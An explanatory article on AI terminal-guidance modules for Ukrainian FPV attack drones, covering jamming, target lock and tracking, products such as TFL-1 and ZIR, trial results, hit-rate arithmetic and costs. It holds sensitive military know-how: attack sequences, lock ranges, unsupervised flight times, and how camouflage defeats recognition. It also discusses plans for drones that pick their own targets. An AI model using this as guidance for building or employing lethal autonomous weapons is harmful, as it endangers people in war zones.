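# AI terminal guidance on Ukrainian attack drones

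## What Reuters reported in October 2024 and why jamming mattered

AI terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, is software that steers an attack drone through the last part of its flight, after a person has chosen the target. In Ukraine it appears mostly on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that often carry explosives and that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. The software runs on a module added to an existing drone. A speaker in *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, said the module sometimes consists of a camera and a chip. The pilot flies towards the target by hand and marks an object in the camera image, a step called target lock. The software then follows that object and flies the drone into it, even if the pilot's radio link fails.

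The link between a drone and its pilot often fails on this front because both armies jam it, drowning it out with strong radio signals. The modules are Ukraine's attempt to let a drone finish an attack without that link.

The practice became widely known through *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*, a report from Kyiv by Max Hunder that Reuters published on 31 October 2024. Kateryna Chernohorenko, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, told Reuters that Ukrainian manufacturers had "several dozen solutions" on the market and that the armed forces were receiving them. She said the forces were using them in a targeted way, in special operations.

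Chernohorenko's figure is a count of products. It doesn't show how many companies made them or how many drones carried a module, because one company can sell several products and many drone makers can buy the same one. The only maker Reuters named was NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that had by then sold over 15,000 copies of its targeting software. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, said that a pilot selects a target through the drone's camera and the drone flies the rest of the way on its own. In NORDA's case, the article's opening claim that drones were reaching targets "without being piloted" applies only to the final approach.

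Vovchuk said drones using the software had definitely destroyed three tanks and had hit many logistics targets and field headquarters. He also said it was not always possible to confirm a strike visually, because jamming is so heavy around valuable targets. Jamming therefore makes the software's results harder to verify, as well as creating demand for it.

Hunder also did not report any tests. The Christian Science Monitor reprinted the article a day later as *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, with a subheading about "early tests" in which automated drones were far more likely to hit, but the article's only support for this is an official's forecast. The article does not mention The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that is now among the leading makers. The company disclosed its products, including the TFL-1 module, only in July 2025, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian developer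 of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were flying the company's own drone with that module on board, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

### How jamming stops an FPV drone

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes flying first-person-view (FPV) drones in combat. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas region. The usual drone has four propellers, measures seven to twelve inches along each side and carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive, which it detonates by flying into the target. The pilot, often as far as 10 kilometres away, wears goggles that show the view from the forward camera. To save money, the drones have no compass or satellite navigation,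 so the pilot relies on knowing the terrain and on spoken directions from a navigator. The drones also cannot really hover or fly slowly, so in a manual attack the pilot has to make quick corrections by eye and send each one by radio.

Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that the pilot sends commands on one set of frequencies and the drone sends video back on a separate channel. A jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the frequency in use, so the receiver can no longer pick out the real one. When the commands stop arriving, the drone either drops to the ground or continues in a straight line, according to an earlier Reuters report from July 2024; some models can return to base. Losing only the video is nearly as bad, because the pilot may still control the drone but cannot see where it is going.

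The most common small jammers transmit in every direction, protecting a dome-shaped area around them. Ukrainska Pravda reported that this area typically has a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and that directional antennas reach several kilometres but only along a narrow angle. Those figures describe Ukrainian equipment. If comparable Russian jammers perform similarly, a pilot attacking a position protected by one keeps control for most of the flight and loses it within the last few hundred metres, so even a short stretch of automatic steering would be useful. According to Hubina, the TFL-1 takes over for the last 500 metres.

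In Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, Ihor Shutyi, who commands the electronic warfare company of Ukraine's 56th Brigade, describes how jamming spread. In late 2022, near Donetsk, his unit met almost no jamming, and one small commercial drone survived six months of missions. In January 2023 the unit moved west to Huliaipole and lost or damaged three such drones within two weeks. When his brigade received its first jammers, around September 2023, infantry commanders saw no use for them and passed them to the reconnaissance platoons. That December, Russian FPV drones began to attack in large numbers, with eleven hitting one position in a single day, and the same commanders started signing requests for jammers without reading the forms. By early 2024, drivers were reporting that Russian drones fell in front of their pickup trucks.

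Production figures fit his chronology. A director of Kvertus, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told the Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* in early 2024 that the company had made dozens of anti-drone rifles at the start of the invasion, hundreds of devices the year before and thousands by the time of the interview. The same article cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think-tank, that Russia had one large jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front, in addition to the small sets that cover groups of soldiers. In October 2024 Reuters reported that equipment that had once protected only the most valuable hardware had become common in trenches and on regular vehicles.

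In Jajcay's records of one Ukrainian team, enemy jamming caused 31% of sorties to fail. About 3% more failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3% because of interference from other drones. The sample is small and comes from one of the most intense sectors of the front, and Jajcay blamed part of the loss on commanders who ordered flights when Russian jammers were almost certainly running. Even so, he considered the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle to using the drones, ahead of bad weather, darkness and faulty parts. A year after the first article, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) described jamming devices as ubiquitous on the front lines in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*.

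### The radio horizon

A pilot can also lose the link without jamming. The radio signals that control these drones travel in nearly straight lines, so a hill, a building or the curve of the Earth can block them. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine is deploying new drones to target Russian armor beyond radio horizon* defines the radio horizon as the distance at which the Earth's curvature blocks the video signal.

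That distance depends on height. Over smooth ground, a drone at distance *d* from an antenna at ground level stays in view only above a height of about *d*²/2*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. The minimum height is 8 metres at 10 kilometres, 31 metres at 20 kilometres, and 71 metres at 30 kilometres, which was roughly the reach of a radio-controlled FPV drone in 2025. A drone diving on a truck 30 kilometres away would therefore lose contact about 70 metres above the ground. Raising the antenna or relaying the signal through a second drone lowers the minimum height, while trees, houses and ridges raise it.

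At the shorter ranges Jajcay's team flew, obstacles caused most of the problems. His pilots lost the signal as the drone descended towards its target, and they couldn't reach some targets because a tall building or hill was in the way. To work around this, they climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped inertia would carry it there, but Jajcay found this much too imprecise for hitting a doorway or basement entrance.

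If the pilot has already locked the target, terminal guidance can steer the drone to it after the radio link is lost, whether a jammer or a hillside cut the link. A director at WarBirds, a Ukrainian drone company, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm had used automatic targeting modules to set up strikes from three kilometres away and 800 metres up, a height at which the drone was still in radio contact, and that the pilot had nothing to do after that.

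### The forecasts of 2024

In October 2024 Reuters cited an unnamed Ukrainian official who had told the agency in July that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that drones with AI would hit about 80% of the time. Reuters' July report has the same three figures but attributes them to Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's accelerator for defence technology. The two articles therefore almost certainly rest on one person's estimates.

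Makarchuk told Reuters in July that Brave1 was already planning for a front line on which pilots would have no connection to their drones. The article described a handful of Ukrainian start-ups working on three kinds of software. One kind recognises targets and flies drones into them, another navigates by comparing the terrain with a map, and the third coordinates groups of drones. Swarmer, which was working on the third kind and had also begun to develop target lock, had tried its system in battle only as an experiment. Price was the main hurdle, because the front was about 1,000 kilometres long and used up thousands of FPV drones a week, so a module had to be cheap enough to lose with every flight. Makarchuk estimated that a simple system that could lock onto a shape in the camera image would add about $150 to the cost of a drone. For comparison, Jajcay put the materials for one FPV sortie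 at about $500.

Between July and October, the coverage moved from start-ups developing a product to a ministry receiving dozens of products. Part of that change was probably in what officials were willing to disclose, since NORDA had already delivered more than 10,000 copies of its software by the time Chernohorenko spoke.

Samuel Bendett, who studies military robotics at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think-tank, commented in both articles. In July he said that AI control would probably need a human in the loop, a person who approves each target before the attack, to keep the software from choosing wrongly. In October he told Hunder that automation would likely be important in the next phase of the war but was not yet widespread. He saw "small scale application" by developers competing to become the standard choice, using relatively simple technology that was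 often on commercial sale before the war. This agrees with Chernohorenko's remark about special operations and is the safest reading of the situation in late 2024. Trench Art, a publication that follows the war, dates the large-scale arrival of AI targeting on FPV drones to 2025.

### Fibre-optic drones

Fibre-optic drones are an alternative to AI guidance for overcoming jamming. They unwind a thin cable as they fly and use it instead of radio to carry commands and video, so jammers can't block the signal. Russia began to deploy these drones in 2023, according to 404 Media's *war and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber optic* (2026), and Ukraine soon copied them. Shutyi writes in Euromaidan Press that conventional jamming collapsed when they arrived in large numbers at the end of 2024.

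Al Majalla's *How fibre-optic drones are reshaping warfare* says the cable adds weight, makes the drone less agile and can snag on trees, rubble or power lines. A longer cable is more likely to snag. In 2025 Jajcay reported that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range, and by 2026, 404 Media found that rising cable prices were reducing the advantage further.

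In return, the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. A drone with terminal guidance carries no cable, so it can carry more explosives, but the pilot must first bring it by radio to a point from which it can attack. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* notes that the mission may fail if jamming cuts the link before then. Ukrainian forces have continued to buy both types. In the National Guard, cable use has grown the most. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models had grown from about a fifth of the Guard's drones to 70%.

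## How a module takes over the last part of an attack

A pilot whose drone carries a guidance module still flies most of the attack by hand. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots in Ukraine were still steering manually, while neural networks (programs trained on example images) recognised objects and handled the final stretch.

### From launch to impact

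CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a complete attack with VGI-9, which drone manufacturers told the think-tank is one of the most widely used targeting systems. Before the mission, the crew enters a PIN code to unlock the targeting function. An enemy who captures the drone can't use the function without the code.

The pilot then flies towards the target area, with an enlarged view in one corner of the screen. If jamming disrupts the link, the pilot can switch on a cruise function that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. In this phase, the software only keeps the drone level and on course.

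The pilot searches the picture, chooses a target and puts the marker on it. Vladyslav Piotrovsky, who runs the Ukrainian company Dwarf Engineering, says that on most systems the marker sits in the centre of the screen, so the pilot has to turn the whole drone to aim. His company's module lets the pilot move the marker around the picture while the drone cruises, he says in Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones*.

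The pilot then locks the module onto a target. When The Fourth Law demonstrated its module to CSIS, the pilot spotted a moving truck in the zoomed part of the image and flipped a single switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the onboard computer took over the controls. One algorithm located the truck in each new frame of video, and a second one flew the drone. Roughly, if the truck moves to the left of the picture, the drone turns left, and it keeps correcting until it hits the truck.

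While the radio link lasts, the pilot can still intervene. A VGI-9 pilot can nudge the drone during its final descent to choose which part of a vehicle it hits. Dwarf's module lets the pilot shift the marker during the attack or cancel the attack, even at the last moment. Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer do any of this, so the lock is the last human decision that is certain to take effect.

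Automatic steering also helps when nobody is jamming. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among pilots' difficulties. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers 44 to 67 metres in that time, so a pilot chasing a car is reacting to an old image. The onboard computer avoids this delay because it gets its images directly from the camera.

### Following an image and recognising an object

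The simplest way to hold a target is to track it. When the pilot locks, the software stores the patch of image under the marker, then searches nearby in each new frame for the area that most resembles it. The software doesn't have to identify the object, so it can follow a tank, a doorway or a bush, provided the object stands out from its background. But the tracker may start following something else when the image changes, for example because the target grows larger as the drone gets closer, a truck turns and shows its other side, or smoke drifts across.

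Developers train a neural network to recognise targets by giving it many labelled pictures of objects such as trucks and tanks. The network then picks out similar objects in new pictures and gives each one a label and a confidence score. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed this to a reporter for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Some Russian vehicles near the front of his images scored up to 90%, and those further back scored lower. A network like this can find a truck again after a tree has hidden it, which a simple tracker may fail to do. But it can only label the kinds of object it was trained on, and the label "truck" doesn't show whose truck it is.

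Makers combine tracking and recognition because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The tracker follows the vehicle the pilot chose from frame to frame, so the drone doesn't switch to a similar truck. Recognition keeps the tracker on the vehicle when the vehicle's appearance changes. In The Fourth Law's demonstration, a separate neural network redrew the truck's outline as it moved, and the company told Hubina that its system determines the type of target and flies to the target's centre. Makers differ in how much they emphasize recognition. Nazar Bihun, chief executive of NORDA Dynamics, prefers to call his company's products autonomous control systems. He told Ukraine's Arms Monitor for *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy* that they may include individual AI components, such as a model that classifies military equipment.

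A pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder in November 2025 that his guidance system both tracks the target and has a "memory bank" trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he places the marker roughly during the approach, the software adjusts it to the vehicle. He gave a distance of two to three kilometres, which must be the distance between the drone and the car. He had used the system to attack what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and said of that strike, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

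Reuters did not name his product. The 58th's commander told Hubina that its pilots had flown TFL-1 since March 2025. But a brigade can use several systems, and two to three kilometres is well beyond TFL-1's published distances.

Mex's account also suggests that the pilot does not always pick the target alone. The pilot chooses the car, and the software determines which pixels belong to it. With one vehicle on an empty road, this only corrects the pilot's aim. If two vehicles are close together and the marker falls between them, the software may in effect choose one. The pilot could correct a wrong choice only while the link still worked and he could see the picture.

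### TFL-1 and The Fourth Law's plan

The best documented of these products is The Fourth Law's TFL-1. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which draws on reporting by Le Monde, lists three modes. In green mode the pilot tracks the target by hand, in red mode the AI takes over targeting, and blue mode uses an enhanced neural network intended for armoured vehicles. The module also has a cruise function similar to VGI-9's. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that if the pilot loses control because of jamming, the drone can switch to cruise and continue along its path until the pilot regains control. Cruise can't finish an attack, because the drone has no locked target.

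The claimed distance over which TFL-1 steers has grown. Velhan put it at the final 400 to 500 metres, and a soldier who took part in an early trial said the module could track a moving target from 400 metres. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives 500 to 1,000 metres for the Lupynis-10, The Fourth Law's own drone. In July, DroneXL (2026) reported on the Kolibri 10 Advance, which combines TFL-1 with an airframe from TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest FPV producers. Its pilot can designate a target from up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. These are the companies' specifications, and a pilot who can lock on at 1,000 metres in good light may not be able to do so on an ordinary day at the front.

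The Fourth Law calls this Level 1 autonomy and has published a plan with five stages:

1. Terminal guidance, which the company mass-produces as TFL-1.
2. Autonomous bombing. The pilot designates a target, and the drone drops a munition on it, climbs away and hands back control, so that the crew can use it again. The company launched a module for this, TFL-2, in 2025.
3. Autonomous search and destroy, in which neural networks find and follow targets themselves.
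4. Navigation without satellite signals, using stored maps and onboard sensors.
5. Automatic take-off and landing. The company gave CSIS the example of sentry drones that wait in front of a trench, scan the sky and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones.

Four of these stages automate flying or the release of a weapon, while in the third the software would choose the target. The company told CSIS that it hopes to combine the first three stages so that the pilot only has to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, its founder, told the news site WhoWhatWhy that it was already testing drones that take off, identify targets and pursue them. The company was more cautious in its forecast to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, saying that AI would reduce operators' workload over the next two to three years without replacing them, and might carry out certain standardised missions independently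 in five to ten years. The Kolibri is at the first stage, and DroneXL noted that nobody had claimed it could hunt for targets on its own.

### Underdog and ZIR

NORDA's targeting system, Underdog, divides the work between pilot and software as TFL-1 does. Underdog works on both multicopters and fixed-wing aircraft, whereas Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that TFL-1 could not yet be used on fixed-wing drones. NORDA also sells a separate system, StableLink, that holds a drone's course and height under jamming. It is most useful on relay drones, which stay in the air for long periods to extend the radio range of other drones.

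ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, makes a module about the size of a bar of soap that runs a network trained on publicly available data. CSIS reported that the module detects targets automatically before locking onto them from a kilometre away, and can operate autonomously up to three kilometres away. The company says the module has a precision of roughly 90 centimetres and can hit targets moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. CSIS doesn't specify when the pilot approves a target the module has found, but it concluded that people still made the decision to attack across the Ukrainian systems it studied.

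ZIR's software can identify infantry, artillery, air defence systems and tanks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Correctly identifying a minivan does not help the pilot judge whether soldiers or a family are inside. The company is working towards drones that search a set zone and attack what they find there, which would require some other way of making that judgement.

### How long the drone flies on its own

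How long the automatic phase lasts depends on how far the drone is from the target when the pilot locks on, and on how fast it flies. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the Lupynis-10 a top speed of 80 kilometres an hour, or about 22 metres a second. The table applies that speed to the reported distances, assuming the target stands still.

| Distance | Time at 80 km/h | Where the distance comes from |
|---|---|---|
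| 400 m | 18 seconds | TFL-1, lower figure (Velhan) |
| 500 m | 22.5 seconds | TFL-1 at its public launch (Hubina) |
| 1,000 m | 45 seconds | TFL-1 on the Kolibri (DroneXL); average recognition range in combat (CSIS) |
| 2,000 m | 90 seconds | Recognition range in the best conditions (CSIS) |
| 3,000 m | 135 seconds | ZIR's limit for autonomous operation (CSIS) |

A faster drone, flying at 70 miles an hour (about 31 metres a second), covers 500 metres in 16 seconds and 2,000 metres in 64.

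A moving target changes these figures more. If a truck drives away at 40 kilometres an hour, a drone flying at 80 that locks on from 500 metres needs 45 seconds and a kilometre of flight to reach it. If the truck drives towards the drone, the same 500 metres takes 15 seconds. A Lupynis-10 in level flight could not catch a vehicle fleeing at 80 kilometres an hour. For a module to hit a vehicle moving at that speed, as some claim, the drone must be faster or gain speed in a dive, or the vehicle must be crossing or approaching.

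The pilot can also watch the automatic flight and cancel it until the link fails. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers reach about as far as the Ukrainian ones, 200 to 300 metres. Suppose a pilot locks onto a stationary vehicle at 500 metres and the link holds until the drone enters the jammed zone. The pilot then has 9 to 13.5 seconds to change course or abort, and the drone flies for about as long again beyond anyone's control. Locking on from further away gives the pilot more time but doesn't change how long the drone flies uncontrolled. A long-range jammer or a hill could cut the link much sooner, leaving almost the whole run unsupervised.

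Even 20 seconds is long enough for the scene to change. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 200 metres in that time and could stop beside people who were not in view when the pilot locked onto it.

### A test against a moving car

A WhoWhatWhy reporter watched The Fourth Law's team test its system near Kyiv. An old Lada fitted with protective metal nets drove up and down a test road while an operator launched a small drone nearby. An employee suggested starting from 200 metres with a steep dive. The operator locked onto the car, the green marker in the centre of the screen turned red, and the drone adjusted its path and dived. Just before impact, the operator took back control and aborted the attack so the car could be used again. The team repeated the attack from several angles.

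The test shows that the software could follow a moving car and that a person could stop the attack very late. But it was an easy case, because the team knew which car to attack and where it would drive, and the suggested 200 metres is at most half the distance published for TFL-1. The abort depended on a working radio link, so that run could not show what the drone does without one. WhoWhatWhy concluded that the system was nearly impossible to evade, but the test is weak evidence for that, because the car was on a test road and its crew were on the testers' side, with no smoke, no trees to hide under and no reason to try very hard to escape.

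### Where the software struggles

Distance is the most basic limit. A truck that is 40 pixels wide in the picture at 250 metres is only 10 pixels wide at 1,000 metres and 5 at 2,000. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels in size. A better camera helps, but good sensors, particularly thermal ones, are expensive to put on attack drones that are used only once.

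Fog, rain, snow and darkness worsen the picture from both ordinary and infrared cameras, according to CSIS. Soldiers on foot are harder targets than vehicles. Velhan reports that an engineer named Tony told Le Monde it is extremely difficult to recognise soldiers with confidence without advanced optics. In towns, dense buildings can confuse even sophisticated sensors and well-trained operators.

Sources disagree about how well the software handles decoys and camouflage. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS lists these among the things that confuse recognition software, but it also found that AI can pick out decoys that fool the human eye. An engineer at The Fourth Law told WhoWhatWhy that its system could tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones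 regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. The officer's account deserves more weight than the engineer's because he had no product to sell and was describing tests at the front.

The officer was talking about finding targets, but with terminal guidance the pilot finds them. If a network overlooks a camouflaged tank, it does little harm as long as a person has already marked the tank and the tracker can follow the patch. This weakness would matter far more at the third stage of The Fourth Law's plan, when nobody marks the target first.

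Recognition can also fail when the target or the ground no longer looks like the training images, for example because snow has fallen or the enemy has repainted its equipment. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, told Euromaidan Press that the Russians repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. A year later, Euromaidan Press (2026) published a photograph of a Russian military vehicle painted in zebra-like stripes to disrupt AI-assisted targeting. The photograph shows that Russian crews take the software seriously, but it doesn't show that the stripes work. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining their networks on recent footage, so a module's performance depends partly on how current its software is.

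Following the right object doesn't guarantee an accurate hit either. CSIS found that operators expected a strike within a "reasonable impact radius", close enough to hit a tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. A Ukrainian serviceman with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that terminal guidance sometimes works adequately, but that a gust near the ground can carry the drone off course, and that the algorithm can't bring it round for a second pass. NORDA learned about such conditions at the front. Bihun told ITKeyMedia that the company believed its first samples were ready when it sent them out, but then spent eight months fixing faults, many of which nobody could have reproduced in a laboratory.

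## How well the modules work and how widely they are used

Most of the published hit rates for terminal guidance come from companies that sell it or people who work with it. CSIS reported the highest figures, a rise in the strike success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. It based these on agreement among "multiple interviewees" from Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not on its own measurements, and gave no count of flights.

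The Fourth Law claims that its TFL-1 module makes missions several times as successful, but it doesn't give a success rate. When it announced new funding in 2025, it put the gain at two to five times, according to Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone*. The announcement quoted the commander of the 58th brigade, who called TFL-1 "a truly effective system" but gave no figures. By September 2025 the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, was claiming a gain of two to four times, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. In July 2026 razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* called the same gain "documented", but the company was still the only source for it.

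Bumblebee is an attack quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to DroneXL, its sales pamphlet advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70% and mentions more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. It is not clear whether the hit rate covers all of those flights, some of them or only tests.

The figures from the pamphlet and the CSIS interviews seem to agree, and both are close to the 80% a Ukrainian official forecast in 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because people in a small industry repeat each other's numbers.

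### Checking the arithmetic

CSIS's summary of the gain, "three to four times", matches only the low end of the range its figures imply. A rise from 20% to 70% is a 3.5-fold gain, while a rise from 10% to 80% is eightfold.

CSIS's figures for drones used per target are more plausible. It reported a fall from "eight or nine" to "one or two". If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, independently of the others, a crew needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average, which is 5 to 10 drones at a 10–20% hit rate and about 1.3 to 1.4 at 70–80%. The reported fall is about right if the unguided drones were hitting 11–13% of the time.

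To have a 90% chance of at least one hit, a crew needs more drones than the average number per hit. It needs 15 at a 15% hit rate but only two at 75%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice they are not, because a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next.

The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS put the success rate of most cheap FPV missions at 10–15%, but that of highly skilled pilots at 30–50%. A rate of 70–80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times what skilled pilots already achieve. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, The Fourth Law's fourfold gain is possible only for crews that start at 25% or below, and its earlier fivefold gain only for crews at 20% or below.

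A drone has to get close enough to lock onto the target and then finish the attack, so its chance of a hit is

P(hit) = P(reaching lock range) × P(hitting from there).

A module mainly improves a drone's chance of hitting once it reaches lock range. Suppose half of a unit's drones reach that range and its pilots hit with 30% of those, for an overall hit rate of 15%. A module that hits 90% of the time after lock would triple the overall rate to 45%, but even a perfect module could not raise it above 50%. CSIS's overall rate of 70–80% can be right only if at least that share of drones reach lock range.

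Jajcay's records of one Ukrainian team suggest that reaching 70–80% would be hard. Jamming and radio interference together caused about 37% of the team's sorties to fail. If a module had prevented all of those failures, a unit starting with a 10–20% success rate would reach 47–57%. The remaining gain would have to come from correcting pilots' mistakes, because software can't prevent failures caused by faulty batteries or fog. One team's records aren't conclusive, but they suggest that 70–80% is more likely a result for good conditions than an average for the front.

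The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found the same bottleneck. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the short-range drones used along the front. Crews struggled to get quadcopters within range of a target, the drones had trouble following moving vehicles, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Guidance worked normally on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Another manufacturer said in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch.

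A longer lock range eases this problem because the pilot doesn't have to keep the link for as long. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reported that NORDA's early modules could steer for the last 400 metres, and its fifth software version, in summer 2025, for the last 2,000. If crews can use that distance in combat, the module improves both terms of the equation.

### The official trial of 2026

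In September 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry and Brave1 announced the results of a trial of guidance modules from seven makers. Brave1 called the trial the first test of the technology on such a scale under a single scenario, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026).

*Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026) describes a test for multicopters larger than 10 inches that could carry at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven teams passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

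Two hits in three attempts is a lenient standard. A drone with hit probability *p* passes with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), so one that hits only half the time still passes half the time. The seven products made at most 21 flights in total. If they were all equally good, the most likely hit rate given six passes would be about 76%, but rates from roughly 50% to 95% would fit the result reasonably well.

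The trial is still better evidence than the makers' own figures, because a buyer set the task and one product failed. It also suggests progress since May 2025, when the manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. But it mostly tested what happens after the pilot has found a target, and the published rules contain nothing about jamming.

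It also had no comparison group. Nobody has published a trial in which pilots flew the same attacks with and without a module, so the size of the improvement remains unmeasured. If the effect is as large as CSIS reported, a trial would not need many drones to confirm it. Twelve flights without a module would produce about two hits at a 15% hit rate, and twelve with one would produce about nine at 75%. Confirming an increase from 15% to 30% would take more than a hundred flights of each kind.

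### Reading combat results

Soldiers who work with these weapons are less enthusiastic than the makers. Technicians, including a captain who integrates new technology into the 13th Khartia Brigade, one of Ukraine's most sophisticated units, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons were often "brittle", could do only a few things and hit less accurately than a skilled pilot. The modules could still produce a large average gain. A skilled pilot with a clear picture can aim at a weak point or abandon a bad approach and try again, but the module has the advantage when the picture disappears or the pilot is new. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. The modules probably help inexperienced crews and heavily jammed units most.

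A strike near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, shows why combat results are hard to count. A pilot had twice used ordinary quadcopters to attack a suspected Russian drone team in warehouses there, but jammers had stopped both attacks. A second pilot, Lipa, then locked a Bumblebee onto one of the buildings. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody knew whether it had harmed any soldiers, but Lipa expected the Russians to move.

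One person might record that as a direct hit and another as a strike with no confirmed effect. The crew knew about it only because another drone was filming, and crews without a second camera may never learn what a jammed drone did. Lipa also got the Bumblebee for a target that ordinary drones had already failed against. Using modules on hard targets like this makes them look less effective than they are, while giving them to the best crews makes them look more effective.

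A direct hit may not stop the target. In April 2025, a Russian armoured vehicle with anti-drone protection kept moving after one Bumblebee drone hit it, until a second immobilised it, according to DroneXL.

Rewards may also affect the strike records. Ukrainian units earn e-points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reported that destroying a target with a guided drone earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias ($242). This gives crews a reason to credit the module even if the pilot steered all the way to the target. There is no public evidence that crews do this, but analysts using the records would need to check for it.

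*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026. This is good evidence of wider use but almost no evidence about accuracy, because using ten times as many guided drones with an unchanged hit rate would produce the same increase.

### Prices and the cost of a hit

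The Fourth Law's module cost around $50 to $100 when CSIS looked at it, less than the $150 that Brave1's Max Makarchuk had estimated in 2024 for a simple system. In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy priced its Vyriy-10 with TFL-1 at 18,500 hryvnias, then about $448. Azhnyuk said the module added only about 10% to the cost, or roughly $41. That is a little below CSIS's range, perhaps because the module's camera replaces the one the drone would otherwise carry.

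A night version of The Fourth Law's own drone, with a thermal camera, sold for 48,000 hryvnias in July 2026, according to razomua.media. The thermal camera appears to cost far more than the guidance.

The table shows the estimated cost of a hit with a $407 drone and with the $448 guided version. The estimates apply the claimed gains to an assumed 15% hit rate for unguided drones, the middle of CSIS's range. They leave out the explosives, the crew's time and any drones used for scouting or relaying signals.

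| Drone | Assumed hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a module | 15% | 6.7 | $2,710 |
| With a module, two times as effective | 30% | 3.3 | $1,490 |
| With a module, four times as effective | 60% | 1.7 | $750 |
| With a module, at CSIS's middle figure | 75% | 1.3 | $600 |

The modules can be worth buying even if they fall short of the large claims made for them. A module that adds 10% to the price of a drone pays for itself once the hit rate rises by a tenth, from 15% to 16.5%, or from 40% to 44% for a skilled pilot. A $100 module on a $350 drone would have to raise a 15% hit rate to a little over 19%. Counting the cost of explosives on each flight lowers the threshold further. This may explain why the ministry recommended products after so few test flights. The extra e-point makes the choice easier for a unit, since a single confirmed kill earns it more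 than half the price of another guided drone.

### From 10,000 drones to mass production

According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds the country built that year. The official purchase can't have been the whole market, because NORDA alone had sold 15,000 copies of its software by that October, but that was still less than 1% of the year's output.

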